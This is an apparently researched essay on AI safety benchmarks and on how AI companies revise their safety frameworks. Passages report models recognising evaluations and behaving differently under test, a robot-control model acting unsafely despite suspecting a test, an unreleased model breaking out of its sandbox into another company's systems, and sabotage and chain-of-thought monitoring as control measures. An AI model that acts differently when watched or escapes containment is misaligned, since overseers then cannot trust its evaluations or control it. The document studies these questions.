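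Later evidence suggests that the charge doesn't apply to every safety benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found negative correlations between tests of harmful requests and tests of harmless ones, the weakest of which was −0.67. Two tests with that correlation can't both have a correlation above about 0.41 with any third measure, including general capability. So scores on at least one test in each pair rise only weakly with capability, if at all. A benchmark's builder can check this more directly by training two versions of the same model, one with additional safety training. If the new benchmark scores them differently and the old one doesn't, the builder has evidence that the new one measures something besides capability, though perhaps only a habit of refusing.

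### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

More capable models might also score better on safety tests because they are better at recognising them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests. The main measure was how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 76%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89%. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

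The choice of ordinary transcripts affected the results. In a separate experiment, all six models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings. To show that a new test is harder to recognise than an old one, researchers should therefore use the same judges and the same ordinary transcripts for both.

Li and colleagues asked the models to make these judgements, so we can't infer that the models make them unprompted, or that they behave differently when they judge a prompt to be a test. The models may also be reacting to the prompts' format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, and the best scored 71% on the same measure. On a set of prompts where a test-like format no longer gave the answer away, the best score was 62%,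 and Gemma 2 9B fell from 68% to 51%, about chance.

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with various introductions. The models complied 18.0% of the time with no introduction, 13.2% when the introduction said a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The drop under grading therefore may not mean that the models behave better because they are being tested. Telling a model that it is being tested may also have a different effect from letting it work that out.

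*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports how models behaved when they suspected a test without being prompted to. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of its other runs. Two other open models showed the same pattern. The models may have been more suspicious of tasks that were easier to refuse, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then poured a hazardous liquid anyway.

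Models can often recognise tests, but there is less evidence about how much this changes their behaviour. Anyone who replaces a test because models recognise it should show that models recognise the new test less often and that its results are closer than the old test's to the behaviour recorded in ordinary use.

### Few builders maintain their tests

A builder can also repair an old test, but this seems uncommon for safety benchmarks. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build them. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that a prompt would enter training data as soon as he shared it, so he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to, but he never found out whether anybody was using it.

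The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on a constantly revised mix of internal tests, deliberate attacks on their models, user logs and feedback. One participant thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Another worried that good scores give developers a false sense of safety.

They also disagreed about what to do when the people labelling the data disagree about what is harmful. A builder of a mental health benchmark had held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring his clinicians closer to agreement. Another participant thought that a benchmark should preserve such disagreements, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. Higher agreement among a new version's raters is an improvement if the old raters had misunderstood their instructions,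 but it may be a step backwards if the builder achieved it by dropping the difficult cases.

Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people, whom they found mainly through their own networks, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. None of the five specialised in weapons or loss of control, where benchmark builders may have more reason to keep their tests current. The interviews do suggest that an old benchmark may survive because nobody has examined it, so its age is weak evidence of quality.

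### Reasons to keep an old test

An evaluator who drops a test can no longer compare new models directly with old ones, and converting scores only partly restores the comparison. Even a saturated safety test can be worth keeping. If every model refuses every request for a nerve agent recipe, the test can't rank the models, but it would still reveal a problem if the next model refused only 90% of the requests. The evaluator can add a harder test and keep running the old one.

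People also know more about an old test's faults than a new one's. Evaluators with a list of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified can leave them out, though this doesn't undo the leaks. Evaluators had no such list for SWE-bench Pro when OpenAI recommended it, and they had to wait about five months to learn how many of its tasks were broken.

The builder may also have a stake in the result. A critic complains in the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that self-improvement was the only dangerous ability for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluators. A company that builds the test, runs it and sells the model has an interest in a low score for dangerous abilities. OpenAI did publish the evidence against its own recommendation, but its stake is still a reason to want evidence that others can check. In 2024, OpenAI released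 all of its developers' labels for SWE-bench, so anyone could see why it had discarded a task.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue against relying on any single replacement for a different reason. If the field uses one benchmark to decide which research is worth pursuing, they argue, researchers will have nowhere to develop ideas that don't suit it, and making AI safe may depend on ideas whose use nobody can foresee. They want the field to use several kinds of evaluation at once.

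### The theory built into a benchmark

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a field can replace its tests and keep their deepest fault, an unquestioned theory of the ability being tested. Anyone who builds a benchmark has to decide what counts as evidence of an ability, and that decision assumes a theory of what the ability is. Developers then train models to do well on the benchmark, and researchers start to treat a high score as proof of the ability. Eventually people forget that the theory was a choice, and work that doesn't raise the score stops counting as progress.

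Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. It assumes that the thing we want to measure stays the same, but Kalaitzidis thinks that people also redefine that thing to fit the measure. Suppose evaluators define safety as refusing harmful requests, and each new benchmark has harder requests, fewer leaks and a better answer key. Every replacement might be an improvement for reasons anyone could accept. But if a developer trains a model to ask a distressed user what is wrong before deciding whether to refuse, that behavior won't raise the model's score on any of these benchmarks.

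Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit. The auditor states the ability claimed for a system, identifies the theory behind the claim, works out what a system would need to have that ability, and checks whether a system without those things could still pass the test. He tries the audit on a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI that learns autonomously. One of their tests compares how many attempts a system and people need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well because of its earlier training, without learning much during the test. He would interrupt the feedback the system gets from its surroundings, which should make it do worse if it learns from that feedback.

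The history of SWE-bench partly supports Kalaitzidis. All three versions took their tasks from the histories of software projects and relied on the projects' own tests. OpenAI moved to a new version twice before it traced many of the faults to this shared design. Programmers write such tests to check a particular change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. But it discovered the problem by examining individual tasks and failed attempts, without a new theory of what programming is. This counts against Kalaitzidis's stronger claim that people can't see such limits while working within the approach that creates them.

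Kalaitzidis's audit may also demand too much of a safety test, because it rejects any benchmark that a system can pass without the right internal mechanism. If someone asks for a nerve agent recipe and doesn't get it, it makes no difference to the potential victims whether the model understood the danger or a filter caught the word "sarin". But the mechanism matters when conditions change, since the filter would miss a request that described the chemical without naming it. He says we should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well, but he leaves that comparison to later work.

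## How do AI companies argue for changing their own safety criteria?

AI companies usually say they are changing their safety criteria because of what they have learned. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all rewritten their safety frameworks since 2025, citing experience with earlier versions. Some of what they learned was about AI models and tests, so outsiders can check it, much as engineers checked the tasks in SWE-bench. Other lessons were about what a company could realistically promise while its rivals promised less. Even if such a lesson is true, people may still disagree about the new criteria because they disagree about how much risk a company should take.

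### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company published in 2023 and labelled "Beta", covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Version 2, from April 2025, doesn't. OpenAI moved several other abilities at the same time:

| Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked |
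| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication become research categories |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI measures a tracked ability whenever it releases a model that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards in case the model crosses a threshold. For a research category, it works on threat models (accounts of how the harm could happen) and better tests, but sets no High or Critical threshold.

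OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains its selection of risks by five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace how AI would lead to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

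OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. Severity is probably one. If a model helped to swing a national election through thousands of fake conversations, OpenAI's definition would count the harm as severe only if the result killed or injured thousands of people or did enormous economic damage. Someone who thinks a stolen election is a severe harm in itself disagrees with OpenAI about which harms matter, not about the evidence. No measurement of how persuasive models are would change their mind.

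The argument could also be circular. OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same version that dropped persuasion, so saying that persuasion fails them won't convince anyone who doubts them. The last criterion does have a fairly good independent justification. A company has to prepare in advance for a harm it can't undo, but it can look for influence campaigns while they are running and cut off the people behind them. OpenAI now relies on such investigations, on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. It also argues that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on tracing where online content comes from.

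A person who wanted OpenAI to keep tracking persuasion could accept this argument if the company showed that its investigations catch campaigns early enough. OpenAI mentions the investigations in its announcement but doesn't compare them with what a threshold would have achieved, so its case is incomplete.

OpenAI gave other reasons for the other moves. Much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study that threat on its own. The danger could still be as great as before, though OpenAI also points to physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. For self-replication, it said its threat models weren't mature enough. It also removed the Low and Medium ratings, saying they had played no part in how it ran the framework, a claim outsiders could check against past release decisions. But even a rating that triggers no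 action can give early warning that a model is approaching one that does.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

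The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. How many fewer depends on who gets past the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people a year want help with an attack. OpenAI's current safeguards let 2% of them through, the rival's let 20% through, and OpenAI is considering weaker safeguards that would let 10% through. Everyone who fails with OpenAI's model then tries the rival's.

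| What decides whether an attacker succeeds | Successes with OpenAI's present safeguards | Successes with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's skill | 200 | 200 |
| Luck on each attempt | 216 | 280 |

If success depends on skill, anyone who can beat OpenAI's safeguards can also beat the rival's, so 200 people succeed whatever OpenAI does. If it depends on luck, OpenAI's weaker safeguards help 64 more attackers succeed, even though they let through half as many people as the rival's. OpenAI would still be "more protective" in both cases. That condition is easy to meet when the rival has hardly any safeguards, so the decision depends mostly on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, which requires evidence about how attackers behave.

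Small increases can also add up. If five developers use a clause like this in turn, and each raises the overall risk 3% above its previous level, the total increase is about 16%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own adjustment made little difference, and OpenAI's three conditions don't limit the total increase.

### "Sharpened" definitions at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One level covers models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework defined this level as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, "e.g. 2x". Version 3.0, from September 2025, still refers to a substantial acceleration but omits the figure.

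Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's announcement of version 3.0, that they have "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. They give no separate reason for removing the figure. A definition can become sharper in their sense, by focusing on fewer cases, while becoming vaguer about which cases those are. Suppose AI tools let researchers do in four months what used to take ten, a 2.5-fold speed-up that exceeds the old example figure. Under version 3.0, DeepMind's staff have to decide whether that speed-up is substantial, and a critic who disagrees with their decision cannot cite a number against it.

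DeepMind could reply that 2x was only ever an example, and that the figure was too precise because nobody has an agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress. But it is just as hard to measure whether progress has become "substantially" faster. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has the same weakness, yet it still includes a figure, a fivefold speed-up. With even a rough number, outsiders can see where a company would start to worry. Removing the 2x figure may not have made any model more dangerous, but it will be harder to tell whether DeepMind has kept its word.

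Other edits in version 3.0 widened the framework. The previous version took an exploratory approach to misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend), based on warning levels for deceptive reasoning. DeepMind added procedures for models that could accelerate AI research to a destabilising degree. Before releasing a model that reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has made the risks manageable. It now extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of these research models. Flynn and colleagues explain that such a model might act without direction and that developers will probably build it into their own work. Supporters of the old rule should find this persuasive, because a model can escape its operators' control before release as well as after.

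DeepMind also added a level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier. The two companies could have made these choices while agreeing about what models can do. DeepMind had studied how generative AI manipulates people and thought it could turn that research into a threshold. Its definition also includes changes that build up over many interactions, whereas OpenAI requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Better data on how well models persuade would help both companies apply their rules but wouldn't show which rule was right.

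In April 2026, version 3.1 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI had removed its own lower ratings a year earlier because it wasn't using them. DeepMind had a better reason to want lower levels after version 3.0 reserved the main thresholds for the gravest threats, because it then needed another way to see a model approaching those thresholds.

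### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for better safeguards, and on Risk Reports about its models.

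Anthropic had several reasons for changing its safety criteria. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models knew too much biology to be shown safe by low test scores, but high scores didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Some safeguards it had planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state attackers, were more than one company could achieve alone. Governments and other developers also had not adopted comparable rules.

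The problem with the tests is a good reason to change them or demand other evidence. It doesn't support dropping the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could also wait until it can tell.

The argument from impossible safeguards looks like Laudan's advice to give up aims that nobody can achieve. But the promise had the form "don't continue without these safeguards", and a company can keep a promise like that by not continuing. Anthropic could have carried it out, at the price of falling behind. So this reason depends on what Anthropic thought would happen if it fell behind, which is the argument about rivals:

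1. If Anthropic pauses alone, less careful developers will carry on and set the pace.
2. Anthropic will then lose influence over the industry and find it harder to do safety research on the strongest models.
3. So a pause by Anthropic alone could make the world less safe.

The argument may be sound, but it relies on hard-to-check estimates of how much a pause delays the most dangerous models, how quickly others catch up, and how much safer the industry is because Anthropic is near the front. It is also equally tempting to every developer. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, yet all four can use the argument to justify carrying on.

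Whether rivals' failure to copy Anthropic's promise is a new reason to change it depends on what the promise was for. If Anthropic made it partly so that other companies would copy it, their failure to do so for two years is evidence that it was a poor way to achieve that, and Laudan would tell the company to look for a better one. If the aim was to make sure that Anthropic itself never trained a model it couldn't control, what other companies did has no bearing on whether the promise worked.

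Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still wants companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and encouraging others to do the same. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, so he doesn't consider them a good trade for the racing, and he adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei's evidence for the strategy, which thezvi quotes, is that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This supports the claim that a leading company can spread good habits, but it doesn't show that they spread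 fast enough to make up for a faster race, as premise 2 requires.

### Facts about tests and choices about risk

The companies' reasons fall into four kinds, and evidence can settle more of the dispute for some kinds than for others:

| Reason for the change | Example | What evidence could show | What would still need a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old criterion measured badly | Anthropic's biology tests | Whether scores predict what people can do with the model | How much error to accept |
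| The threat model changed | DeepMind's reviews of internal use | How a model could cause the harm | Which harms count as severe |
| The company couldn't carry out the commitment | OpenAI on nuclear weapons, Anthropic on security | Whether anyone can run the test or build the safeguard | Whether to stop or to continue with less protection |
| Rivals did not follow | OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's pause | What rivals have released and how they react | How much risk to add when others are adding more |

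Only the first row is mainly about measurement. A change in the threat model often begins with a discovery about what models can do, but a company also has to decide which harms to try to prevent, as the opposite decisions about persuasion and manipulation show. The last two rows are mostly about strategy and acceptable risk.

A company can make different kinds of changes to its safety criteria sound alike by describing them all as better measurement. For example, "We learned that our thresholds were ambiguous" sounds like a correction to a measurement, and it may be one if the company responds by writing clearer thresholds. But if the company removes the consequence of crossing a threshold, it needs a further argument about risk.

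Strategic reasons for changing safety criteria can be legitimate, since a developer that ignored its rivals completely could do real harm by stopping at the wrong moment. But critics can accept every fact in a strategic argument and still reject its conclusion, because the people who bear the risk from a release aren't the same people who lose if the company falls behind.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

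In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI said the breach was not the only reason for the changes and described them as part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable.

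When OpenAI published version 2, it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, while it was still preparing the next version. OpenAI does not appear to have published that version by early December, so it has classified its first Critical models under a version it had already decided to replace.

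OpenAI changed its practice without waiting for the new text. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind, and halted many research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company acknowledged its earlier safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

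One of those assumptions was about sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test and train models. In November, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors every internal deployment where a model can use tools.

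The sandbox breach is the strongest reason given for any of the revisions discussed here. People who trusted the old arrangements did so because they thought a sandbox would contain the model. They can see that one didn't, so they can agree that something had to change without accepting a new theory of risk. But the breach doesn't show that the new protections are sufficient, and OpenAI's models may be unreliable at predicting whether a sandbox would stop their successors.

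Without a published text, outsiders also can't compare the old criteria with the new ones. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is evidence that the standards have some effect on release decisions, but outsiders can't learn from it what the threshold is or whether a weaker result would have passed a month earlier.

### Limits that rise as safety improves

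On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed standards for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build more capable AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive threshold.

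In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if a limit moves whenever a company wants to pass it.

A limit can move and still constrain developers. Suppose developers agree not to train a model beyond a certain level until a monitoring system catches 99% of the sabotage that outside testers plant in a model's work. Once the system reaches 99%, they can move to the next level, and their reason for moving doesn't assume the higher limit is right. The agreement would become worthless if the developers could lower the requirement to 95% as they approached the limit, or if they ran the test themselves and nobody checked it.

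OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet contain such details. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a version of it on 22 November, asking developers to stay within common limits until they reached "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Pachocki also didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. So Downes's objection applies to the proposal as it stands, though not to rising limits in general.

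If rivals agreed to common limits, none could defend weaker safeguards by saying that the others had failed to follow. Such an agreement would remove the main argument for both OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's decision on pauses. It would also require Google, Anthropic, Meta and others to accept the same measurements while competing intensely.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To set common limits, developers need a common measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

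> log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

For example, a model that gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 has a log-perplexity of about 0.77. Its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so it is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores mean better predictions.

Pachocki's argument is that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. Later techniques mainly draw that intelligence out, so he thinks progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores that OpenAI published from its main set of test texts:

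| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 reasons productively in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model begins to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet identify |

Pachocki also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested or trained. He could make more of the advantage this gives perplexity. An evaluator can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen without knowing whether the model is behaving well only because it is being tested. But a developer close to a limit would have an incentive to overstate its model's perplexity, so somebody else would need to hold the test texts and check the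 result.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out a serious gap in the measure, which is that it covers only pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the move to models that reason at length. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but those would have had to capture nearly all of the progress in those years.

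Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief has objected. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total −ln p of 900. One company's software divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,100. The first model's log-perplexity is then 0.90 and the second's is 0.82, so a rule that stops models scoring below 0.85 would stop only the second. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but that wouldn't help if one company's training data resembled the test texts more closely. Even OpenAI's own trend is somewhat uncertain, since the company admits that it had little unseen text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its graph is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this.

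Critics of the metric have still welcomed the data. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Developers could reach a dangerous level without crossing a limit on computing power, whereas a limit on perplexity would account for gains in efficiency.

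Developers couldn't determine where to stop from a score alone, even if it were perfectly comparable. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these scores, and OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Developers who set a limit of 0.70 would therefore be deciding how far to go without knowing which abilities to expect, although they could better measure how far they had gone.

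### Anthropic asks for laws and delays its next model

In September, Amodei argued that Anthropic and its competitors had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and the work of preventing harm needed time to catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, returned to the subject in November with proposals for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five principles:

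- Companies must assess risks before they train models and use them internally, as well as before they sell them.
- Government agencies or authorised third parties test models and can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days prevents a model from developing its own successor without human involvement.
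- Regulators can block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if the developer lacks matching safeguards.

The last principle resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that a regulator would enforce it on everyone. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise. If pausing alone is dangerous because rivals carry on, a rule that also stops the rivals removes that danger, at least among companies subject to the law.

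Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its cybersecurity and alignment work. Amodei said the delay was not prompted by a safety incident or a credible suspicion of one. The delay is consistent with the February policy, which removed an obligation to pause but left the company free to do so. Outsiders therefore can't hold it to doing the same next time.

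The company has also introduced a trial waiting period of 14 days after it finishes training a model, during which nobody may use that model for research into the capabilities of the next one. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days before a model can build its successor unaided, a more dangerous activity that could justify a longer wait. Anthropic could test whether 14 days is long enough by recording when its staff discover faults in each new model. If they were still finding serious faults on the thirteenth day, the period would be too short.

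## What does the record of revisions show?

*Silent Revision*, which Zhu completed in September 2026, found that when AI companies revise their safety frameworks, they weaken existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthen them. It also found that the companies' published accounts of these revisions leave out or blur most of the changes. So the reasons companies give in public, such as DeepMind's claim to have sharpened its definitions, cover only part of what they changed.

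### How Zhu traced the changes

Seven of the twelve developers with a published framework have revised it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared the texts before and after twelve revisions, commitment by commitment. A commitment here is any statement by a company about what it does, will do or may do, so weak promises count as well as firm ones.

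Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version to see whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. With the new commitments added, this produced 710 entries. An entry is a material change if the company altered any of the six features listed earlier, such as the commitment's scope or the strength of the obligation. Changing "will" to "may" is material. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example", because then the rule stays the same.

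Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

| Category | What the company changed | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | A changelog entry with both phrases |
| Partially announced | Microsoft now reviews its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six | A changelog entry about "adjusting the update cadence" |
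| Silent | OpenAI turned a commitment to outside research and government access into an option | Twelve changelog items, none of them about this |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that readers can't identify from the account. It has a strict and a lenient form:

> strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent / all material changes

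Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Zhu classed 140 as announced, 134 as partially announced and 118 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only silent changes and is 118/392, or 30%.

xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu gives it no rate. This leaves the least open company out of the average. If we count xAI's 88 material changes as silent, the strict rate rises to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

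### Results by revision

The last column covers only changes to existing commitments, and counts removals and relocations as weakenings.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
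| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | none | none | 65% |

The rates depend on how finely one divides a document. If a company writes one vague line about a section where Zhu finds three changed commitments, that line counts against the company three times. Zhu therefore recalculated the rates by section, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

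Long explanations didn't make the changes easier to find. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, but readers couldn't identify 58 of the 86 changes from them. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The strict rate was 61% for companies that itemised their changes and 70% for those that described them in prose, but with only eight revisions this difference could easily be due to chance.

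Zhu found lower strict rates where companies had published more separate items (rank correlation −0.58). I don't think this shows much, because the correlation shrank to −0.13 when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

A redline, which is a copy of the new text with every edit marked, almost by definition shows changes more completely than a prose account. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, but readers could have identified only three from Anthropic's two prose accounts of the same revision.

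### Do companies mostly weaken their commitments?

Companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes to existing commitments. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out. Zhu counts commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened. Without these, the share is 70%.

There were three exceptions. DeepMind strengthened most of the commitments it changed in version 3.1, and so did Meta in version 2. xAI strengthened three of the four it changed between August and December 2025.

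The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them Meta's. Counting each as a strengthening would give 249 strengthenings and 230 weakenings, but that would be too generous, since a new commitment may say only that a company "may" do something. Still, the record doesn't show that frameworks as a whole have become weaker. Companies have loosened many old commitments and made many new ones, and counting them can't show whether the new ones make up for the loosened ones.

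A count also gives every change the same weight. Meta strengthened 13 commitments and weakened 11, but weakening its rule against releasing high-risk models could matter more than the other 23 changes combined.

### Weakenings are harder to spot

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings went undisclosed (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings went undisclosed at a higher rate in every revision that came with an account except Anthropic's first, or seven of eight. Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases, since OpenAI strengthened only two commitments and Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened only four.

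The gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, which counts vague mentions. Companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings out of their accounts altogether. They mention both about equally often, but are more likely to be vague about a weakening. In a typical example, readers of Microsoft's line about its "update cadence" learn that the timing changed but not that reviews may now be half as frequent.

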